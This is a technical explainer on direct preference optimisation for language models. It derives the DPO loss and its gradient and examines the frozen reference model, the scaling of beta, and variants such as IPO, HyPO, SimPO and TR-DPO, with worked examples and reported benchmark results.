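# Direct preference optimisation with a frozen reference model, length normalisation and token weights

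## Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a judge's verdict on which response is better. Training raises the model's probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs no separate scoring model because it compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point, token by token (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and adds up the differences. Researchers have since modified this sum by dividing each response's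 total by its number of tokens and by giving some tokens more weight than others.

### Completions, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a completion, the text that a model writes in answer to a prompt. The probability of the whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so the logarithm is a sum:

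$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, called a policy in this literature. If a three-token completion has token probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its probability is 0.1 and its log-probability is $-0.69 - 1.39 - 0.22 = -2.30$.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to increase this sum for example answers that developers have collected for a set of prompts. A loss mask restricts the sum to the tokens the model should learn to write, normally the assistant's, and leaves out the prompt, user turns, tool output and padding. SFT gives the model good answers to imitate, but it doesn't show which plausible answers are worse.

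A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen completion $y_w$ and a rejected completion $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model generates both completions and a human labeller picks one. The pair records only which completion the labeller preferred. It contains no scores and doesn't show how much better the chosen completion was or which sentence decided the choice.

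### A model of the choices and a penalised objective

To learn from such pairs one needs a hypothesis about how the choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry on paired comparisons. Each completion has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

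Two completions with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one leads by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by 3, its chance is 95%. The chance depends only on the difference in reward, so adding 100 to the reward of every completion of a prompt would not change the predicted choices.

RLHF uses this model to fit a reward function to the pairs. It then looks for a policy that earns high reward without going far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

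$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over completions sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise, and the coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how heavily the objective penalises it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A fitted reward function is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

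Maximising this objective normally requires reinforcement learning, because the average is over text that the policy generates. The developer has to sample completions, score them, update the policy and sample again, typically using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DPO avoids this loop by solving the maximisation analytically.

### Deriving the loss

Take one prompt. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's completions, the reward and the penalty fit inside a single expectation, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

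$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution, which reweights the reference model by the exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the expectation leaves

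$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

The last term does not contain $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible completions, A, BC and BD, where each letter is a token. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying each probability by $e^{r}$ gives 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to $Z = 2.793$, so the optimal policy has probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Halving $\beta$ weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model and raises the probability of BD to 0.80.

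For a real model $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text that the model could write, so nobody can train a model by evaluating the formula. It becomes useful when one solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the toy case, the first term equals $-1.027$, $-0.027$ and $0.973$. Adding $\log Z = 1.027$ recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

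The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels and takes the intractable sum with it:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

What remains is ordinary maximum likelihood. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for the difference $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and choose the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss to minimise is an average over the pairs in the dataset:

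$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The log-ratio of a completion, $h_\theta(x,y)$, is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. The completion's implicit reward is $\beta$ times its log-ratio, which equals a Bradley–Terry reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen completion minus that of the rejected one, so the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. When training starts from the reference model, all log-ratios and margins are initially zero, so the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

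Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality, provided that the reference model gives every completion a probability above zero. For any reward function, some policy then has an implicit reward that differs from it only by a term that depends on the prompt. Such a term changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy.

The same margin has another useful arrangement, which Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*. Let $g_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability for the chosen completion minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the same gap in the reference model. Then

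$$m = \beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first gap measures how strongly the policy favours the chosen completion over the rejected one, and the second measures the same preference in the reference model. The reference model is frozen, so the second gap is constant for each pair.

### The loss in tokens

Each log-probability in the margin is a sum over tokens, and the loss therefore has a token form. A token's log-ratio is the policy's log-probability for that token minus the reference model's, both conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Write $h_{w,t}$ for the log-ratio of the $t$-th chosen token and $h_{l,t}$ for that of the $t$-th rejected token. With $T_w$ and $T_l$ supervised tokens (those that the loss mask keeps) in the two completions,

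$$m = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} h_{w,t} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} h_{l,t}.$$

The original DPO loss adds up the log-ratios of all supervised tokens, so it can be called "summed DPO". A language model conditions only on earlier tokens, so an unmasked prompt token has the same log-ratio in the sums for the chosen and rejected completions, and it cancels. Roitman (2026) warns in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that a developer who forgets to mask the prompt will optimise its likelihood, but this overstates the danger for summed DPO. A faulty mask does damage when user turns or tool output appear inside the completions and differ between the two.

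The 2023 derivation treats the whole completion as one action with one reward, so splitting it into tokens is only an algebraic step. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss with each token as a separate action. In their derivation, the term that cancels is the expected value of the common starting point instead of $\beta \log Z(x)$.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a formula for a token's log-ratio in the optimal policy when the reward arrives only at the end of the completion. Define $q$ of a finished completion as its reward, and $q$ of an unfinished one as a soft average over what can follow, $\beta \log \sum_s \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\, e^{q(s)/\beta}$, where $s$ runs over the possible next tokens. In the optimal policy, $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio is the change in $q$ that the token causes. For the first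 token, the change is measured from $\beta \log Z$.

In the toy case, after B the reference model writes C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4, so $q$ after B is $\log(0.6\,e^{1} + 0.4\,e^{2}) = 1.523$. The token B has the log-ratio $1.523 - 1.027 = 0.496$, which is positive because both of the better completions begin with B. C then has $1 - 1.523 = -0.523$ and D has $2 - 1.523 = 0.477$. The sums, $-0.027$ for BC and $0.973$ for BD, are the implicit rewards from before. The intermediate values of $q$ cancel when the log-ratios in a completion are added, but they would not cancel if the tokens had unequal coefficients.

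However, training on pairs does not determine these token values. The loss depends only on the two sums, and many ways of dividing credit among the tokens give the same margin for every pair in a finite set.

### The gradient

The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way. For one pair the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The derivative of $\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model's terms have no gradient, since its parameters are constants. The chain rule gives

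$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\,\beta\, \sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right].$$

A step against this gradient pushes up the log-probability of every chosen token and pushes down that of every rejected token, all with the same coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. (Anyone who checks this against the appendix of the 2023 paper will find the chosen and rejected completions swapped there; the gradient in the main text has the right sign.)

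The common factor depends on how well the policy already orders the pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the 2023 experiments and still the standard starting value in Roitman's textbook, it takes these values:

| Margin | Modelled probability that the chosen completion wins | Chosen log-ratio minus rejected log-ratio | Coefficient on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −40 | 0.098 |
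| −2 | 0.12 | −20 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 20 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 40 | 0.002 |

Badly ordered pairs get a gradient weight close to $\beta$, and pairs with a large positive margin get almost none. Rafailov and colleagues report that raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the rejected one's without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Tokens with the same coefficient can still change in probability by different amounts. The model turns raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is one minus its probability. This derivative is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1. Where both completions open with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel, so training on the pair acts only from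 the first token at which they differ. None of these effects depends on which tokens made the answer good or bad, and a decisive wrong digit has the same coefficient as the comma after it. A longer completion also has more terms in its sum, which affects the margin in ways that need separate treatment.

### The experiments of 2023

The original tests, which Rafailov and colleagues presented at NeurIPS that year, used models of up to six billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, DPO reached higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, while PPO's did so about 57% of the time. Human raters preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. On a dialogue dataset,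 DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's own preferred answers. Rafailov and colleagues built their DPO model for this task from the pre-trained Pythia-2.8B, and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat that base model. The evidence for DPO over PPO therefore comes from the other two tasks. They also found that GPT-4, with a simple prompt, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they used a prompt that asked for concision in the main comparison.

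### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges. The model gives each completion a single reward, so it cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). It also assumes that judges sometimes prefer the worse completion, at a rate that determines the reward difference. Preference datasets often hold only one judgement per pair, so there is no such rate to fit. Since $-\log \sigma(m)$ also keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, how far the policy moves from the reference model depends on the learning rate and on when the developer stops training, as well as on $\beta$.

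The derivation also uses one KL penalty on the whole completion. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of its token log-probabilities, so every token's log-ratio enters the margin with the coefficient $\beta$. If the loss divides that sum by the number of tokens or weights the tokens unequally, the identity between the implicit reward and the solution of the penalised objective no longer holds. Such a loss may still train good models, but it needs a different justification.

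Finally, the policy has to be able to reach the optimum. The minimisation above ran over all possible distributions, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible completions. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that if no setting of the parameters makes the implicit reward equal to the true reward, DPO finds the nearest implicit reward the policy can represent. Which one counts as nearest depends on how often each pair of completions occurs in the data.

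Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1 and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$, which assigns them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Suppose, as an extreme version of their case, that we have unlimited data with flawless labels, but every pair compares the first response with the third. The true reward difference is 1 and the implicit one is $\beta\theta$, so DPO settles at $\theta = 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, this raises the probability of the second-best response to 0.367 and lowers that of the best one to 0.301, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. Maximising the penalised objective directly would move $\theta$ in the opposite direction, to about $-0.05$.

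The example's policy is severely limited by having only one parameter, and the formal analysis covers policies that stay close to the reference model. The example therefore proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs in large models. Some evidence suggests that it matters in practice. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the loss to compensate for the policy's limited flexibility, and in their experiments on language models, the modified method agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

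## What the frozen reference model does

### A constant for each pair

The reference model enters the DPO loss as a single number per pair. The margin is $m = \beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}})$, where $g_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected completions and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap in the reference model. For each pair, $g_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant and has no gradient. The example code in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* (TRL is a widely used library for this kind of training) accordingly runs the reference model with gradient tracking switched off. In the policy's gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$ appears only inside the factor $\sigma(-m)$, so it changes the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction.

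A policy that starts as an exact copy of the reference model has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ on every pair, whatever the data and the value of $\beta$, so developers can use the first logged loss to check a new run. If it is clearly different from 0.693, the two sets of log-probabilities come from different models or different text, for instance because someone loaded the wrong checkpoint or changed the prompt format after scoring the data. Rounding and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) cause small deviations. The check doesn't detect mistakes that affect both models equally, such as swapped chosen and rejected labels or a faulty loss mask.

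Now take a pair on which the reference model gives the chosen completion a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100. The offset is −20, and any policy gap better than −20 brings the loss below 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, training might pass through these stages:

| Policy, chosen | Policy, rejected | Gap | Margin | Loss | Coefficient on every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −120 | −100 | −20 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
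| −115 | −105 | −10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| −110 | −110 | 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| −105 | −115 | 10 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.005 |

In the second row, the loss has more than halved, but the rejected completion is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely than the chosen one. When the two become equally likely, the pair's gradient weight is a quarter of what it was at the start.

According to the derivation, this is the correct result. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. If judges would prefer the chosen completion 73% of the time, $\Delta r$ is 1, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds should improve by a factor of $e^{10}$, and training should stop at the second row. A completion's probability depends on how common its wording is and how many tokens it has, as well as how good it is, and subtracting the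 offset removes what the reference model already contributed. Even so, developers may not want a policy that still favours the rejected answer, and most proposals to change the reference model start from that doubt.

### Choosing the reference and storing its scores

The usual reference is the SFT checkpoint from which the policy starts. Developers want to keep that model's fluency and its ability to follow instructions, and starting with a policy identical to the reference gives every pair the same initial coefficient, $\beta/2$. Common software uses the starting policy as the reference by default. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), which compares the effects of SFT and DPO, reports that LLaMA-Factory, a training package that uses TRL, freezes a copy of the policy when DPO begins if the configuration names no reference. In that study, the copy was the final SFT checkpoint in runs with an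 SFT stage and the base Llama-3.1-8B model in runs that went straight to DPO. With this default, a developer who restarts a half-finished job as a new one, from the latest policy weights, would get those weights as the new reference, and the loss would jump back to 0.693.

If the policy and the reference start as different models, the margin can be nonzero before training for reasons unrelated to the judges' preferences. Suppose such a policy gives the two completions in the pair above log-probabilities of −110 and −108. Its gap is −2, so the initial margin is 1.8 and the initial loss is 0.153. The coefficient is 0.014 instead of 0.050, as though the policy had already learned most of the preference. On other pairs the initial margin is negative, and those pairs dominate the early updates.

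A frozen model always gives the same scores for the same data, so it doesn't need to run at every training step. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes two options. One is to keep a second model in memory beside the policy, and the other is to score the dataset in advance and read the results back during training. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's post-training code, does the latter, scoring everything with the initial policy before the first update. Roitman describes how to do this in TRL, where a single setting makes the software run the reference model over the data once, save two numbers per pair and remove the model from memory.

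For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, this frees about 140 GB across the cluster. Roitman also claims that it doubles the available memory, which overstates the saving for ordinary full fine-tuning. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, count four equally large arrays for every block they train: the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's two running averages. A frozen reference at the same precision adds a fifth array, so dropping it saves about 20% of that part of the memory. The stored scores tie the run to one reference model and one version of the text. Two sums per pair are enough only for losses that use sums, so a loss that weights tokens individually needs the reference log-probability of each token.

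Adapters offer another way to avoid a second model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter, so switching the adapter off gives back the starting model. If the SFT stage also used an adapter, however, switching that one off would give the model from before SFT, which is the wrong reference. Hugging Face therefore describes merging the SFT adapter into the weights and training a new adapter on top, which the software can unload to recover the reference model. Loading two full copies of the model also works but wastes memory.

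### Beta as preference scale and as gradient scale

In the derivation, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller $\beta$ should let the policy move further from it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that $\beta$ also affects the scale of the optimisation.

People usually think of $\beta$ as setting the preference scale. Let $d = g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}$ be the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one. The modelled probability that the chosen completion wins is $\sigma(\beta d)$, so a probability of 88% requires $d = 20$ if $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 200$ if $\beta = 0.01$. Kruzhilov writes $\beta = \lambda/s$, where $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient of the penalised objective and $s$ is the amount of noise in the judges' choices. Doubling both $\lambda$ and $s$ leaves the loss unchanged, so they can't be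 estimated separately from the preference data.

But $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so cutting $\beta$ by a factor of ten makes the first step ten times smaller under plain gradient descent. Kruzhilov measured this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Across a twentyfold range of $\beta$, the initial gradient divided by $\beta$ stayed constant to within about 2%.

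Together the two effects make the policy's drift rise and then fall as $\beta$ grows. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$, drops below some tolerance $\tau$, which stands for gradient noise, the decaying learning rate and the finite number of steps. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau.$$

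When $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the policy does not start to move. $d^*$ is largest at $\beta \approx 4.6\,\tau$. Kruzhilov's runs suggest $\tau \approx 0.0006$. With that value, the formula gives no movement at $\beta = 0.001$, and a $d^*$ of about 460 at $\beta = 0.0028$, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The measured drift also rose and then fell as $\beta$ increased. The final KL divergence per token was 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, and it was lower again for the smallest values of $\beta$.

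Those runs used plain gradient descent, which few developers use for language models. AdamW, the standard optimiser, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor such as $\beta$ cancels. The cancellation fails when the gradients are so small that a tiny constant in AdamW's denominator outweighs that estimate. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of roughly 60,000 pairs with scores from GPT-4, AdamW runs with $\beta$ at or below $10^{-6}$ stayed near a loss of 0.693, while a run with $\beta = 10^{-3}$ learned normally. Kruzhilov finds the cancellation effective in the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. But $\beta$ still matters when the loss has a second term, such as an added SFT loss, because AdamW rescales the total gradient and the DPO part still shrinks with $\beta$ relative to the other part.

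Comparing losses is a bad way to choose $\beta$, because the loss depends on $\beta$ and $d$ only through their product. When $d = 100$, the loss is 0.644 for $\beta = 0.001$ and 0.00005 for $\beta = 0.1$, although the policy has moved just as far relative to the reference. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, one with $\beta = 0.01$ and the other with $\beta = 0.02$ and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates also differed by about 14 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to some 800 instructions. Logging $d$ itself avoids the problem.

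To fix this, Kruzhilov divides the loss by $\beta$ and subtracts a constant so that the loss starts at zero. This leaves the minimum in the same place and removes the extra factor of $\beta$ from the gradient. The change makes $\beta$ cleaner to adjust, but over eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 it showed no significant difference from standard DPO with a matched learning rate. All the experiments used LoRA adapters on models of at most four billion parameters.

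Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for summed DPO on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and to 5.0 for length-normalised DPO on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The second value is much larger because the length-normalised loss divides each log-ratio by the completion's length before multiplying by $\beta$.

### A sweep from 2024

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the strength of the penalty and the choice of reference on models that are now old. They trained two seven-billion-parameter SFT models, one built on Mistral and the other Tulu 2, for three epochs on UltraFeedback and picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss for each. The score below is AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The accuracy columns give the share of validation pairs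 on which the policy assigns the chosen completion the higher probability.

| $\beta$ | Mistral, score | Mistral, accuracy | Tulu 2, score | Tulu 2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

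The best $\beta$ was well below 0.1, the value that earlier projects had used for both model families, and slightly smaller values gave much worse results. The accuracy columns matter more for the argument about the reference. The trained models ordered 72% to 78% of the pairs correctly by implicit reward at every $\beta$, but by plain probability they did little better than chance until $\beta$ was small. Accuracy also kept rising after quality had started to drop, so a policy that ranks the pairs correctly doesn't necessarily write well.

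Liu and colleagues then changed the reference model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a stronger model from the same base, as the reference, the Mistral policy scored 20.25, close to the reference's own 20.55. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored higher, at 34.40, but using it as the reference brought the same policy only to 15.37, below the 16.25 reached with the policy's own SFT checkpoint. The pattern reversed for Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2. The Llama reference raised its score slightly, from 10.46 to 11.17, while the Mistral reference never raised it above its score before DPO and produced degenerate models at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps if it resembles the policy. The scores fit that conclusion, but four combinations of models are weak evidence for a rule, and the study had no measure of resemblance to test it.

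### Whether the reference keeps the policy close

In the penalised objective, the reference model holds the policy near its starting point, because the KL term averages over text that the policy itself generates. DPO is often described the same way, but it has no such term. Its loss depends only on the completions in the dataset, so the policy can change its behaviour on any other text without increasing the loss.

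The toy prompt from the derivation shows how far a policy can move from the reference without changing the loss. Its completions A, BC and BD have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose that the dataset contains only the comparison of BD (chosen) with BC, and that $\beta = 1$. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.178 and 0.322 and another with probabilities 0.99, 0.0036 and 0.0064 both have a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313, but the first has a KL divergence of 0.06 from the reference and the second 0.64. The second policy almost always writes A, which is not in the comparison, and almost never writes BD, the chosen completion.

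A real network can't set such probabilities one by one, so how far it drifts depends on how changes spread from the training pairs to other text, and on the learning rate and the number of steps. Liu and colleagues examined the drift token by token and found that most tokens changed little, but a few changed enormously, and more did so when $\beta$ was small. Some tokens had an average log-ratio of −10, which means that the policy made them about 22,000 times less likely. Among frequent tokens, the probability of the marker that ends a completion fell most.

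The reference model can fail to constrain the policy even on the training pairs. If judges prefer the chosen completion with probability $p$, the average loss is lowest at $d = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. In a dataset with one judgement per pair, the observed $p$ is 1 for every pair, so no positive $\beta$ makes the best $d$ finite.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2024 as a reply to this problem. DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit, whereas IPO maximises the probability of winning itself. In Kruzhilov's notation its loss on a pair is

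$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(d - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The squared loss has a target, and it pushes the policy back if $d$ overshoots. When judges disagree, the best value is $d = (2p-1)/(2\beta)$, which can never exceed $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the two losses have these optima:

| Probability that judges prefer the chosen completion | Best $d$ under DPO | Best $d$ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
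| 0.75 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.0 |

IPO fixes only one of the two problems. Its loss still depends only on the completions in the dataset, so the policy in the toy example could drift towards A just as freely. The initial derivative with respect to $d$ is $-1/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ now makes the first steps larger. IPO can also make the policy worse at ranking pairs correctly. On the pair with the offset of −20, its loss is lowest at a policy gap of −15, where the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

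### Replacing, moving or dropping the reference

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this early stopping "premature satisfaction". Once deployed, the policy generates text from its own probabilities, without the reference model. Yet DPO's gradient fades as soon as the policy beats the reference, even if the policy still gives the rejected completion the higher probability. This can happen when the reference itself favours the rejected completion. Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference that had already been through preference training did so on about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs.

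Their method, HyPO, replaces the offset $g_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, g_{\text{ref}})$. The offset stays the same on pairs where the reference model agrees with the judge and becomes zero on the others. In the worked example, the policy with gap −10 now has a margin of −1 instead of 1, and its coefficient rises from 0.027 to 0.073. The loss on that pair also starts at 2.13, so the check against 0.693 no longer works. In a comparison on Llama-3-8B that changed nothing else, HyPO raised the share of evaluation pairs that the policy ranks correctly from 55.9% to 60.4% and won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO.

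Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but this headline figure is for a version of HyPO that also uses a better reference model and an extra margin of 10. In their ablation on Llama 3, removing both additions reduced HyPO's lead over DPO from 8.9 points to 4.7, so clipping the offset accounts for a little over half of the gain. They also acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO reinforces the mistake more strongly than DPO does.

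SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) takes the more radical approach of dropping the reference model. It scores a completion by its average log-probability per token under the policy alone and requires a fixed minimum margin. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, one that gives every token the same probability. This interpretation is useful but loose, because a uniform model gives every completion the same average log-probability per token. Its offset after division by length is therefore exactly zero, which doesn't account for SimPO's fixed margin.

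AlphaDPO adds the frozen model back to SimPO's loss and uses it to adjust the required margin for each pair. The margin is larger where the policy has gained more than usual over the reference. Among pairs with the same policy gap, these are the ones the reference model got most wrong. AlphaDPO pushes harder than DPO on such pairs, much as HyPO does. Wu and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2 in their best setting.

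Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), by Gorbatovski and colleagues, keeps the loss but updates the reference model during training. If an update simply copies the policy, every log-ratio returns to zero and every pair gets its full initial push again. In the worked example, the first stage takes the gap from −20 to −10, and after a reset the same margin of 1 takes it from −10 to 0. The price is that nothing measures the total distance from the SFT model any more, and stored reference scores go out of date at each update. Yuan and colleagues compared these approaches on AlpacaEval 2, again by length-controlled win rate:

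| Method | Reference | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | frozen | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| TR-DPO | updated | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| SimPO | none | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| HyPO, full recipe | clipped | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

Plain DPO comes last in every column. SimPO removes the reference model, but it also divides by length and adds a margin, so we can't use its lead over DPO to measure the effect of removing the reference.

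Using several references at once has worked poorly so far. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters against seven references with up to 14 billion. On a dataset of safety preferences, six of the seven references, each used alone with a length-normalised loss, beat every mixture. On UltraFeedback, only one mixture beat the single references, by a margin within the noise, and the weighting methods from earlier work broke down numerically within five batches. One of the two mixing formulas may explain part of this, because it takes a weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities, which is dominated by the smallest value. If two equally weighted references give a completion log-probabilities of −100 and −200, the mixture gives it −199.3, so the reference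 that fits the text worst largely determines the offset.

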